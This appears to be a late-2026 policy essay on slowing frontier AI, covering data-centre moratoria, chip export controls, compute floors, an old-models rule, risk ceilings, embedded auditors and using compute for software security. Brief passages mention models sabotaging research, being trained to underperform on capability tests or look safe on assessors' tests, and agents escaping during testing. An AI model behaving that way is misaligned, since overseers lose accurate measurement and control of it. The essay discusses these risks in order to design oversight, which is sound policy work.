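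In Understanding AI's spring article *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, one expert forecaster gave the bill a "less than zero" chance of passing. The House has since become much friendlier, but the bill faces the same presidential veto as the superintelligence ban.

### State pauses and local votes

States and towns have moved faster. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Her order halts projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). At the time, large electricity users in New York, including data centres, were seeking connections for over 12 gigawatts. The moratorium can last up to one year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose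 the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it.

Texas matters more because developers want to build so much there. Requests for grid connections total an estimated 474 gigawatts, though much of that is probably speculative. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection, which led the grid operator to delay its reviews. The pause could delay about 300 large projects but doesn't cover many others, according to *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026). In September, Abbott extended it to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

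Voters went further in November. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict construction in ten states, and a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Ohio, all ten cities and villages backed by a local campaign group voted to write restrictions into their charters. Several of the Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote. The incoming governors of Georgia, Maine and Texas have called for a pause on construction.

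Most of these voters weren't trying to slow AI research. Press reports cite water use as the most common reason for local opposition, followed by other worries such as electricity bills and the loss of farmland. Understanding AI calls the water complaint greatly exaggerated but the worry about electricity reasonable. Residents who defeat a project near their homes may lose interest, and few people have protested against the factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centres. AI safety campaigners can honestly join these residents in asking for local control, but if the campaigners repeated claims about water that they don't believe, that would be another case of hiding their real reason.

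### How much construction the opposition has stopped

*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) gives the best estimate of cancellations. Heatmap's researchers survey public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and count projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. They found at least $260 billion of cancellations in the first nine months of the year, half of it in the third quarter. They think the true figure is higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

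Other trackers use different definitions. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same tracker's figures for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that Relae, a climate company, found fewer cancellations in the third quarter than Heatmap did. Of the 16 cancelled projects Relae counted, local governments denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

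| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 projects blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April to June | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Cancellations | About $130 billion |
| Relae, via McLaren | July to September | 16 cancellations | $64 billion |

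Readers shouldn't add these rows together, since a project delayed in one quarter may turn up as a cancellation in another.

The amounts are large, but developers plan to build far more. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, that developers plan to start between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion is about 9% of that. The company's *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that the number of projects breaking ground is still rising.

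Cancelling a project doesn't always reduce the amount of compute that gets built, either. One developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar data centre a hundred miles to the north. Local opposition has probably raised the cost of building and sent some projects elsewhere, but there is little sign yet that it has slowed a frontier developer.

### When a ban would first bite

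A large data centre often takes around two years to build, though some companies have been much quicker. Most of the projects that towns rejected in autumn 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later, so these rejections can hardly reduce compute before then. If Congress banned new construction in mid-2027 but let current projects finish, data centres would keep opening until about mid-2029. These dates are rough, and Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 could arrive late even without a national ban.

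The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would start limiting data centres within weeks of taking effect, because it also stops half-finished sites and upgrades. But Trump's veto power makes it unlikely to become law before 2029. AI may have fully automated coding by then, in which case the bill could still lengthen the takeoff but not delay its start. A long debate would also give companies a reason to finish their sites early.

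Companies could keep buying and storing chips during the ban, because the bill doesn't forbid it. The stockpile would become an overhang when construction resumed, although chips lose value as better ones come out.

### Who would go short

A construction ban leaves each company to decide how to divide the compute it already has, and companies may cut customers' share before researchers'. Suppose a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research, the shares Gan assumes. Moving 25 percentage points from customers to capability research would speed up that research by about 22% without any new chips, but customers would lose more than half of their compute.

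A company would find it hard to keep putting research ahead of customers, because customers pay for the research and could go to a rival. More likely, it would raise prices and give every use slightly less compute, including safety research. Still, a government that specifically wants to slow research would do better to limit research compute directly than to limit construction.

Companies could also build abroad. OpenAI, for example, has announced a gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. To address this, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has them, so the ban would at first cut off allies as well as rivals. This would strongly encourage those allies to copy the American rules, but equally to look for another supplier.

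A critic writing in Asterisk objected that the bill would use up the American lead pressing other countries to adopt "a bundle of American labor and environmental priorities", when the government could use export controls separately as a safety tool. Readers replied that the bill's findings open with warnings from AI leaders, and that people worried about jobs or electricity may take AI risk more seriously if a bill also addresses their concerns. The readers make a fair case for the bill as a way to build a coalition. But as law, it ties safety to other priorities, as the critic says, so companies could meet every reasonable safety demand and still wait years for Congress to settle the future of work.

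The United States could maintain a construction ban for some time before China caught up in compute. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, so if American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need almost three years to catch up. China could overtake the United States in capability sooner if its researchers used their chips better.

### Export controls on chips

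Export controls, by contrast, slow a country's rivals while its own companies carry on. They buy time only indirectly, by letting the leader slow down for longer without being overtaken. If American companies race regardless, controls on China don't slow progress at the frontier.

Even the indirect gain can be modest. Under the square-root assumption, a 44% cut in the follower's research compute would slow its own research by a quarter. In Gan's full model, that adds only a month and a half to the time it needs to catch up. The gain would be larger if Chinese companies rely more on their own research than Gan's main example assumes.

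Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting American chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month, exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips destined for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The effect will depend on how many licences the government grants and on whether data centre operators can tell who their customers are, since a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary.

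The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. If the longer gap meant research was half as fast, the square-root assumption would imply that those chips supply about three quarters of Moonshot's research compute. That is possible, but a company lobbying against a rule, or explaining a late model to investors, has reasons to exaggerate the rule's effect.

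Critics worry that controls push China to develop its own chips. One reader who replied in Asterisk argued that China is already trying as hard as it can and that experts think it is still years from catching up. The reader and a critic agreed that American leverage over chips is shrinking whatever Washington does, which is a reason to use it soon.

The Washington Sun reported that, as of 3 December, lawmakers were considering tightening the export controls further through the defence bill, and were seeking Trump's approval first. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than a moratorium on data centres. Trump also has less reason to object to stricter controls, because they would slow Chinese companies without requiring American ones to slow down.

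## Rules that set the pace of AI research

Limits on construction and chip exports reduce how much compute a company has but leave the company to decide how to use it. A government could regulate the use instead. On 5 August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four tentative rules of this kind for American companies:

1. A stop, under which companies must use all their compute to serve customers.
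2. Compute floors, such as at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes.
3. An old-models rule, under which only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.
4. A ceiling on the risk each company creates, such as 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

The project would start with the simplest rule and move to harder ones as regulators gained experience. It recommends adopting the floors or the old-models rule, but not both.

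### Stopping research but keeping the products

The first rule allows a company to use its chips only to run its existing models for outside customers. Customers keep the products and the company keeps its revenue, so the rule costs far less than switching off data centres. It delays progress as soon as it takes effect, whatever stage AI has reached.

Auditors inside the company would compare the jobs on its machines with its customers' usage. A frontier training run involves so many chips and engineers that a company would struggle to hide one. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, suggests also installing equipment that lets a data centre run only approved models. Somebody would first have to develop it, and the government would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors alone would be enough within one country.

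Companies could weaken the stop without breaking the rule. Before it began, they could have their models generate training data and store it for later. While it lasted, they could find ways to serve the same customers with fewer chips, which would free more chips for research afterwards. The stop would also take away the compute that safety researchers need. The project therefore treats it as a stopgap, and would skip it if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

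### What the compute floors leave for research

Floors of 70% and 25% leave 5% of compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. The company therefore has the equivalent of 10%. If it used 50% before the rule, and pace rises with the square root of research compute, then:

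new pace ÷ old pace = √(10% ÷ 50%) = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

The company would keep about 45% of its pace. A company that had put more into research would slow down further. According to figures from Anthropic's accounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% includes free users and internal work as well as research. If it were all capability research, the floors would cut Anthropic's pace to about 37%.

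Anthropic would have to use more than twice as much compute as before to serve customers. If customers wouldn't pay for that much, it could lower its prices or give some of the service away. Either would still keep the chips out of research.

A dishonest company could disguise research as ordinary sales in its accounts. It might sell inference to a friendly firm, which would have the model solve thousands of problems, keep the best answers and sell them back as training data. To prevent this, the project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors could trace where a model's training data came from and investigate any customer that was also a supplier. The engineers who assembled the data would also know its source, and according to the project, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

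### Publishing safety research instead of defining it

A safety floor seems to require someone to decide which experiments count as safety research. Regulators would find this very difficult, because much research serves both safety and capabilities, and the company understands its own work better than they do.

The AI Futures Project would avoid the question by requiring the company to publish the results and code of everything it does with its safety compute. The company could still use that compute to make its models more capable, but it would have little reason to, since it would pay the full cost and its competitors could read the results. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

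But full publication could make safety research worse. Researchers learn most from experiments on the company's real systems, and a company that had to publish the code might make them use less realistic systems. The project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the company published any advance in capability.

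A company would probably use these exceptions to cheat. It could develop an improvement that works only with its own secret architecture, publish the result, and withhold the code others would need to use it. Auditors might catch this by checking whether the company's next model contained the improvement. The project would start with a floor of about 5%, which would do little harm even if it all went to capability research, and raise the floor towards 25% once the publication rules worked.

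Regulators would also have to decide whether monitoring counts toward the floor. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' chains of reasoning (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The new monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If monitoring counted, a company could meet most of a 25% floor without doing any new research. Monitoring is valuable, but companies can't publish records full of customers' conversations, so it needs a separate requirement.

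### Taking the chips from customers or from researchers

A government that mainly wanted more safety research could set only a safety floor. The company could then take the extra compute from its customers and leave capability research alone. In Gan's comparison, taking chips from customers reduces their service somewhat now but doesn't delay any models. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new model, but customers also have to wait longer for better models.

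In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 58% if the company cuts service to customers to raise safety research from 5% to 14.8% of its compute. The same cut in service achieves more if it comes early, because knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows. If the company gives safety research 26% of its compute until capability has risen 30% of the way through the takeoff period, then returns to 5%, the chance falls to 52%. The best schedule Gan tested lowers it to 51%. When the chance at full speed is 25%, a similar schedule lowers it to 14%. In each case customers lose about two months' worth of service.

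These results depend on the same guess about how well safety research works as Gan's other calculations, but a safety floor that customers pay for has little downside. If the research achieves nothing, the floor leaves the risk unchanged, whereas slowing capability research would raise it slightly. The floor makes better use of the available time without adding to it.

Capability research becomes the better source if it already uses more than 64% of the company's compute, because losing a small share then barely delays progress. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may have passed that point. Capability research is also the better source if the company couldn't easily use its research chips to serve customers after the takeoff period.

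Gan finds that a regulator could fix the shares before knowing how productive safety research is and lose less than 0.3 percentage points of risk reduction. The exception is safety research that also improves capabilities, where the loss from not knowing could reach 5.9 points. This is a good reason to test the publication rules early.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's compute over four years. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received it. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders reportedly kept turning down the team's requests for chips. In May 2024, its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts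 the team's actual share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

Kahn's account relies on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI had given nobody outside the company the right to check its figures.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded because, as Gan notes, it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, that amount would have been 5% of the total after one year and about 1% after two. A legal floor should therefore be a share of current compute, with regular audits and a penalty for falling short.

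### Auditors inside the companies

All four rules depend on auditors who can observe a company from the inside. OpenAI began a trial of this in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises and can talk to employees. The trial's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and what the assessors may publish. Enforcing compute floors would require something more like accounting, with access to records of every large job on the company's machines.

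Such arrangements are weak because the company can end them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals commented that a company could cooperate while the findings were harmless and restrict access once an audit threatened its training plans. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment were a mild version of this problem. Another reader pointed to banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. Congress could give AI auditors the same right.

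Readers also disputed whether the government could impose the rules. The AI Futures Project thinks it could start imposing them almost immediately. One critic replied that no federal law mentions the allocation of compute, that courts have grown sceptical of novel uses of emergency powers, and that a new law and the regulations under it would take four to six years. Others answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both can be right, since Congress moves quickly only when it's frightened, so supporters should have a bill ready before the next serious incident.

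### Research with nine-month-old models

The old-models rule directly restricts automated AI research. A company could train and sell models as strong as it liked, but could use only older models to write its research code or plan its experiments. At the latest growth rate METR reports, a model nine months old has a time horizon less than a fifth as long as the newest model's.

The rule has three other advantages, according to the AI Futures Project. An older model is less able to sabotage research or to make its successor loyal to itself. The public would also usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, and so would have some experience with it before it began to speed up research. And people who doubt that AI will ever improve itself rapidly might accept the rule, because if they are right it would hardly slow anything.

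Auditors would have to review what the company's models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company could disguise research as product work, or let its engineers consult the newest model through ordinary customer accounts. Auditors could compare the code in the company's research projects with the records of which model wrote it. They would also be suspicious if researchers suddenly produced far more than they could with an old model's help.

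The nine months would be hard to measure because, as a reader of the proposals objected, it isn't obvious when a model's training ends. Developers keep adjusting models after the main run. A company could finish a weak version, wait nine months and then call a large improvement an update. Regulators could restart the wait whenever the weights changed, but that would give companies a reason to put off safety fixes.

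Safety researchers and testers need the newest models, so the project would ideally exempt them. But an exemption brings back the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research. One solution is to allow safety research with new models only on compute used for research whose results the company publishes.

### When the delay arrives

The AI Futures Project ran the rules through its own forecasting model, using two members' median assumptions. Progress under the old-models rule was faster than under the floors at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones. Imposing the floors before AI fully automated coding postponed that milestone but shortened the delay during takeoff.

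Gan's equations, with compute again doubling every six months, give a rough idea of the months involved. Working them through for each rule, with "halfway" meaning half of the rise in capability, gives these times:

| Rule, from the start of the takeoff period | Months to halfway | Months from halfway to the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Stop for the first 12 months | 21.1 | 2.1 | 23.2 |
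| Floors that leave the equivalent of 10% for capability research | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| Research models at least nine months old | 19.6 | 6.0 | 25.6 |

The floors add about ten months, but more than nine of them come in the first half. They add little later because the company's total compute keeps growing, and a fixed share of it grows too. After 14 months, 10% of the company's chips would do as much work as 50% did at the start. The old-models rule adds less time overall but doubles the length of the second half, which carries three quarters of the risk in Gan's scenario. A stop at the start shortens the second half because of the overhang.

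Delay late in the takeoff period helps only if safety research is going well enough. Gan found that if safety research achieved nothing, a stricter 21-month version of the old-models rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, about three times as much as comparable floors would.

Regulators could move more of the delay to the second half by raising the floors as models improved. The project suggests tracking capability with a combined index of benchmark scores, including some private tests. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests, particularly on questions about AI research. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on such tasks. If it improved suspiciously fast, its earlier scores had probably understated what it could already do.

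### A ceiling on risk

The fourth rule directly limits the risk that a company will cause an irreversible AI takeover. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate that risk over some future period, and the regulator would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company whose average exceeded the limit would have to slow down, withdraw a model or improve its safeguards. A company with a strong safety case (a structured argument from evidence that its system is safe enough) could move faster.

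A limit of 1% a month per company adds up quickly. With three companies, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for n months is 0.99 multiplied by itself 3n times. After 17 months:

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40

The total risk has reached 40%. With six companies, reaching that level would take only eight and a half months, so the government should set one limit for the industry and divide it among the companies.

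The AI Futures Project calls even the 1% limit "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a 1% monthly risk is roughly 14,000 times higher per hour. But the project thinks companies would struggle to stay below the 1% limit during a rapid takeoff.

The assessors would have little to base their numbers on. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so no assessor has a track record of predicting one. METR's risk report on the leading companies gives no numerical estimate. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The project favours defining it by early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centres, because a government that waited for mass deaths would probably be too late to intervene.

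Companies have begun to produce some of the evidence that assessors would need. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now writes safety cases and reviews a model before staff can use it and again before release. But the company chooses what goes into the safety cases. It could leave out incidents, or train a model to look safe on the assessors' tests without making it safer. Interviews with employees might reveal either practice, and so might an accident that the assessors had considered very unlikely.

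A company could also pressure the assessors into lowering their estimates, and officials could pressure them into raising the estimates for a company they disliked. Nobody could prove that an estimate was wrong. Compute floors are harder to abuse in either direction, because every company has to meet the same number.

A ceiling delays progress at a late stage, when the models become dangerous. In Gan's scenario, it has no effect until month 13, when capability has risen about a third of the way, and then it slows the company sharply. The AI Futures Project wants the delay at that stage. But a ceiling in one country could raise the risk worldwide if a rival kept racing.

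### Promising both safety and speed

A government would probably want to limit the delay as well as the risk, so that a rival couldn't catch up. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both before anyone knows how productive safety research will be.

In Gan's scenario, the regulator promises that the total risk from all three companies will not exceed about 4.9% a month and that no milestone will be more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would create 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip devoted to safety research, so the work would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

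Gan also describes a plan that would keep them if productivity were at least 69% of his assumption. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then follows its full-speed development path a year late. By then, that path takes only an eighth of the company's chips, and the company gives the rest to safety research. In the worst case the plan allows for, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

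Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. Gan puts the loss at only 13% of the services customers would receive over five years, because he expects most of those services to come later. If safety research were as productive as he assumes, a plan that took less from customers would also leave an 8% risk. It would cut them off for seven and a half months and then give them 39% of the compute. Both plans rely on early discoveries still working on much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models got stronger, the first plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

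A regulator can choose between fixed compute shares and a risk ceiling. Fixed shares produce the same delay however well safety research goes, so poor progress leads to more danger, whereas a ceiling lengthens the delay. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it's half as productive, and 52 months if it's a quarter as productive. The United States couldn't accept the longer delays unless its rivals slowed down too.

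Gan's other results favour compute floors when nobody knows how safety research works. Across ten sets of assumptions, floors lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a ceiling ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise.

### Acting only past a threshold

The day after the AI Futures Project published its rules, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed a more cautious approach. The institute doesn't think automated AI research justifies a slowdown yet. It wants CAISI, the federal AI testing office, to work out in advance which kinds of automated research would create severe risks, and to set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that research.

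Those resources could go towards serving more customers, developing new applications, researching safety or strengthening society's defences. Companies could also use freed compute for security and legal work. The institute expects that progress under this approach could still be much faster than today's. It mainly wants to prevent sudden jumps in capability every week or every day.

The two proposals would move compute to similar uses but start at different times. Members of the AI Futures Project are willing to begin with moderate limits now, while the institute would wait for evidence of danger. The institute's approach gives up nothing if the danger never appears, so people who expect slow progress could agree to it without changing their minds. The institute also criticises the proposed moratorium on data centres for blocking useful applications along with risky research.

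The proposal leaves the hardest decisions to CAISI. The Institute for Progress gives no numerical threshold and doesn't say what would persuade a company to give up its most valuable research. The response to a breach might also come too late, since the government would first have to confirm the breach and then negotiate what to do while the models kept improving.

The institute does recommend preparations that would make the response faster. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and place its own staff inside the companies, and its guidelines would include plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies profitable. A government could combine these preparations with the trial safety floor of 5–20% that the AI Futures Project suggests. The trial would cost companies relatively little, and auditors would already know how to read the companies' compute records if a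 threshold were crossed.

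## Using computing power for security and legal work

A company that takes chips away from capability research has to find another use for them. One proposal is to run AI models on them that strengthen society's defences, for example by repairing insecure software. The models could also do legal work, such as drafting laws, checking whether companies obey them and preparing court cases.

Using compute for security and legal work could buy time in two ways. The more obvious is that chips searching for software flaws aren't training a stronger model. If the pace of progress scales with the square root of the compute used for capability research, a company that cut that research from 50% of its compute to 40% would keep about 89% of its pace, so a year's progress would take about 13.4 months.

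The other is that better defences let people live safely with a given level of AI for longer. The Institute for Progress argues that resilience raises the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary. It estimates that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. On that estimate, defences that could withstand attackers twice as capable would add about five months, even if nobody's AI research slowed down. They would work against both American and Chinese models, without a treaty. But attackers would catch up after those five months unless the defences had improved again.

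The institute thinks the US government wouldn't have needed to restrict Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, if important computer systems had been secure and their operators could have repaired them quickly. In August 2026, the institute expected Chinese organisations to have an equally capable model by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare.

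### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or take over a machine. Somebody has to find it, confirm that it's real and report it to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The maintainers then write a fix, called a patch, which protects users only once they install it. So far, AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities more than it has the other steps.

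In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use, and reports what it finds. Openwall (2026) preserves the company's count from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Projects | Known to be patched | Not known to be patched |
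|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers fixed about 100 a month, while Anthropic reported about 650. Even if Anthropic reported nothing more, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing queue at their current pace.

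The security company VulnCheck is more critical. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

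Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck used the ledger's narrower "fixed" label, so 629 is probably the better estimate of repairs. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has some incentive to play down a competitor's free list. On either count, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

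Maintainers also disagree with Anthropic about how good the reports are. Outside reviewers judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be real, but Cornelißen points out that they had checked only about a sixth of the total. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, while nine were still pending. Each false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a patch. In a passage reposted by longform.social, Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly.

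Human checking is a bottleneck that more chips wouldn't remove. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. The new service lets projects sign up for free scans, and some have agreed to receive unchecked reports. This reduces the load on Anthropic's reviewers by leaving more of the checking to the maintainers.

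Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanner, which found 120 flaws in 15 projects. His team checks each flaw and sends a reproducible demonstration with the report, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. He is not a neutral judge of his own product, and a few friendly projects may be easier to work with than 680. But his result suggests that some of the compute now used to find flaws would be better used to reproduce them and to write and test patches.

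Repair can be faster when the organisation that finds the flaws also owns the code. Microsoft, for example, can pay engineers to write patches and send them directly to customers' machines, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Microsoft is also a Glasswing partner, and Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's ledger omits flaws that such companies find and quietly patch in their own software. Anthropic's figures therefore probably undercount the project's repairs.

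### When a patch helps attackers

Publishing a patch can create a dangerous race between attackers and defenders. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, and AI makes that faster. Meanwhile, everyone who runs the software has to test and install the patch.

If the developers of a programming language used by many websites released an emergency fix for a critical flaw, cautious operators might limit access to their sites until they had installed it. That would be tolerable once or twice a year, but if AI found such flaws every week, they might have to choose between frequent shutdowns and installing patches they hadn't tested.

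Keeping flaws secret for longer wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody else's AI may find them too. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. VulnCheck attributes duplicates to other people finding the flaws first, though some may be repeats among Anthropic's own findings. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the risk of rediscovery led Anthropic to shorten the time it gives maintainers to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change makes sense if attackers would find the flaws anyway, but it gives overloaded maintainers a third as long to fix the serious ones.

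### Proving that software cannot crash

Formal verification could avoid some of this work of finding and fixing flaws. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and looks for failures, so it can miss an input that an attacker later finds. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, and a computer checks each step. If the proof is valid, nobody has to review thousands of possible flaws by hand.

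Until recently, formal verification took too much expert labour for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years, and sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof could succeed.

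The proofs cover less than "123 secure libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 particular ways of calling the code, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. They rule out crashes and memory errors under those conditions. People still have to decide what is worth proving, because a program that never crashes could still give a stranger access to somebody's account if its designers wrote the wrong rule.

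Even so, this seems a better use of a large amount of compute than another search for bugs. The Institute for Progress also supports the "Great Refactor", in which AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. It hopes to secure the most important libraries before 2030. A separate three-year programme, Operation Patchlight, would give defenders AI tools and free compute. If AI fully automates coding in 2027 or 2028, both projects would still be unfinished when they were needed most, which is a reason to start soon.

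Biological defence is harder to improve with chips alone. The institute argues that attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, whereas defenders need factories, stockpiled masks and air-cleaning equipment. It recommends spending $80 million a year on detecting new diseases early. A government that redirected compute to biosecurity without paying for physical defences might gain very little time.

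### Keeping a rival from stealing the lead

Patching public software doesn't protect the AI companies' model weights, and a single theft could wipe out a lead. The Institute for Progress thinks well-resourced states could already steal the weights.

The companies are trying to improve their security. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company has also put sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. The number of fixes is weak evidence of whether a foreign intelligence service could still get in, since the service needs only one route and could bribe an employee instead. Anthropic also has more than 30,000 unpublished findings in its vulnerability ledger. Many may be duplicates or false alarms, but the list would also be valuable to steal.

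The think tank RAND has estimated that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept, or $277–345 million at a scale useful to a large organisation. A frontier company or the government could afford that. The facility could also make it harder for a model to escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But the weights also exist on the much larger clusters that train the model, which would need protection too.

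The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capability research while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead. For example, suppose an American company is eight months ahead of a Chinese rival and could train a superhuman model in six months, but needs nine months to build defences against theft. If it races and the rival steals the model, its lead falls to zero. If it waits three extra months for the defences, it keeps a lead of five months.

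Waiting gives a larger average lead than racing if racing carries more than about a 38% chance of theft. If the defences take a year, the company has to wait six months and keeps a lead of only two months, so waiting is better by this measure only if the chance of theft exceeds 75%.

The example assumes that the defences work perfectly once they are ready. It also leaves out the slowdown in the rival's copying, which would help the company that waits. Still, the argument depends on how quickly security can improve, so it supports a short delay with urgent work on protecting weights much better than a long delay in which security improves slowly.

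### Drafting laws, checking compliance and going to court

Evidence about legal work is much thinner than about security. Most of it comes from ordinary legal practice, and some is old by the standards of AI. Legal work is also harder to test. An engineer can run a program to see whether a patch works, but there is no similar way to test a statute before Parliament passes it.

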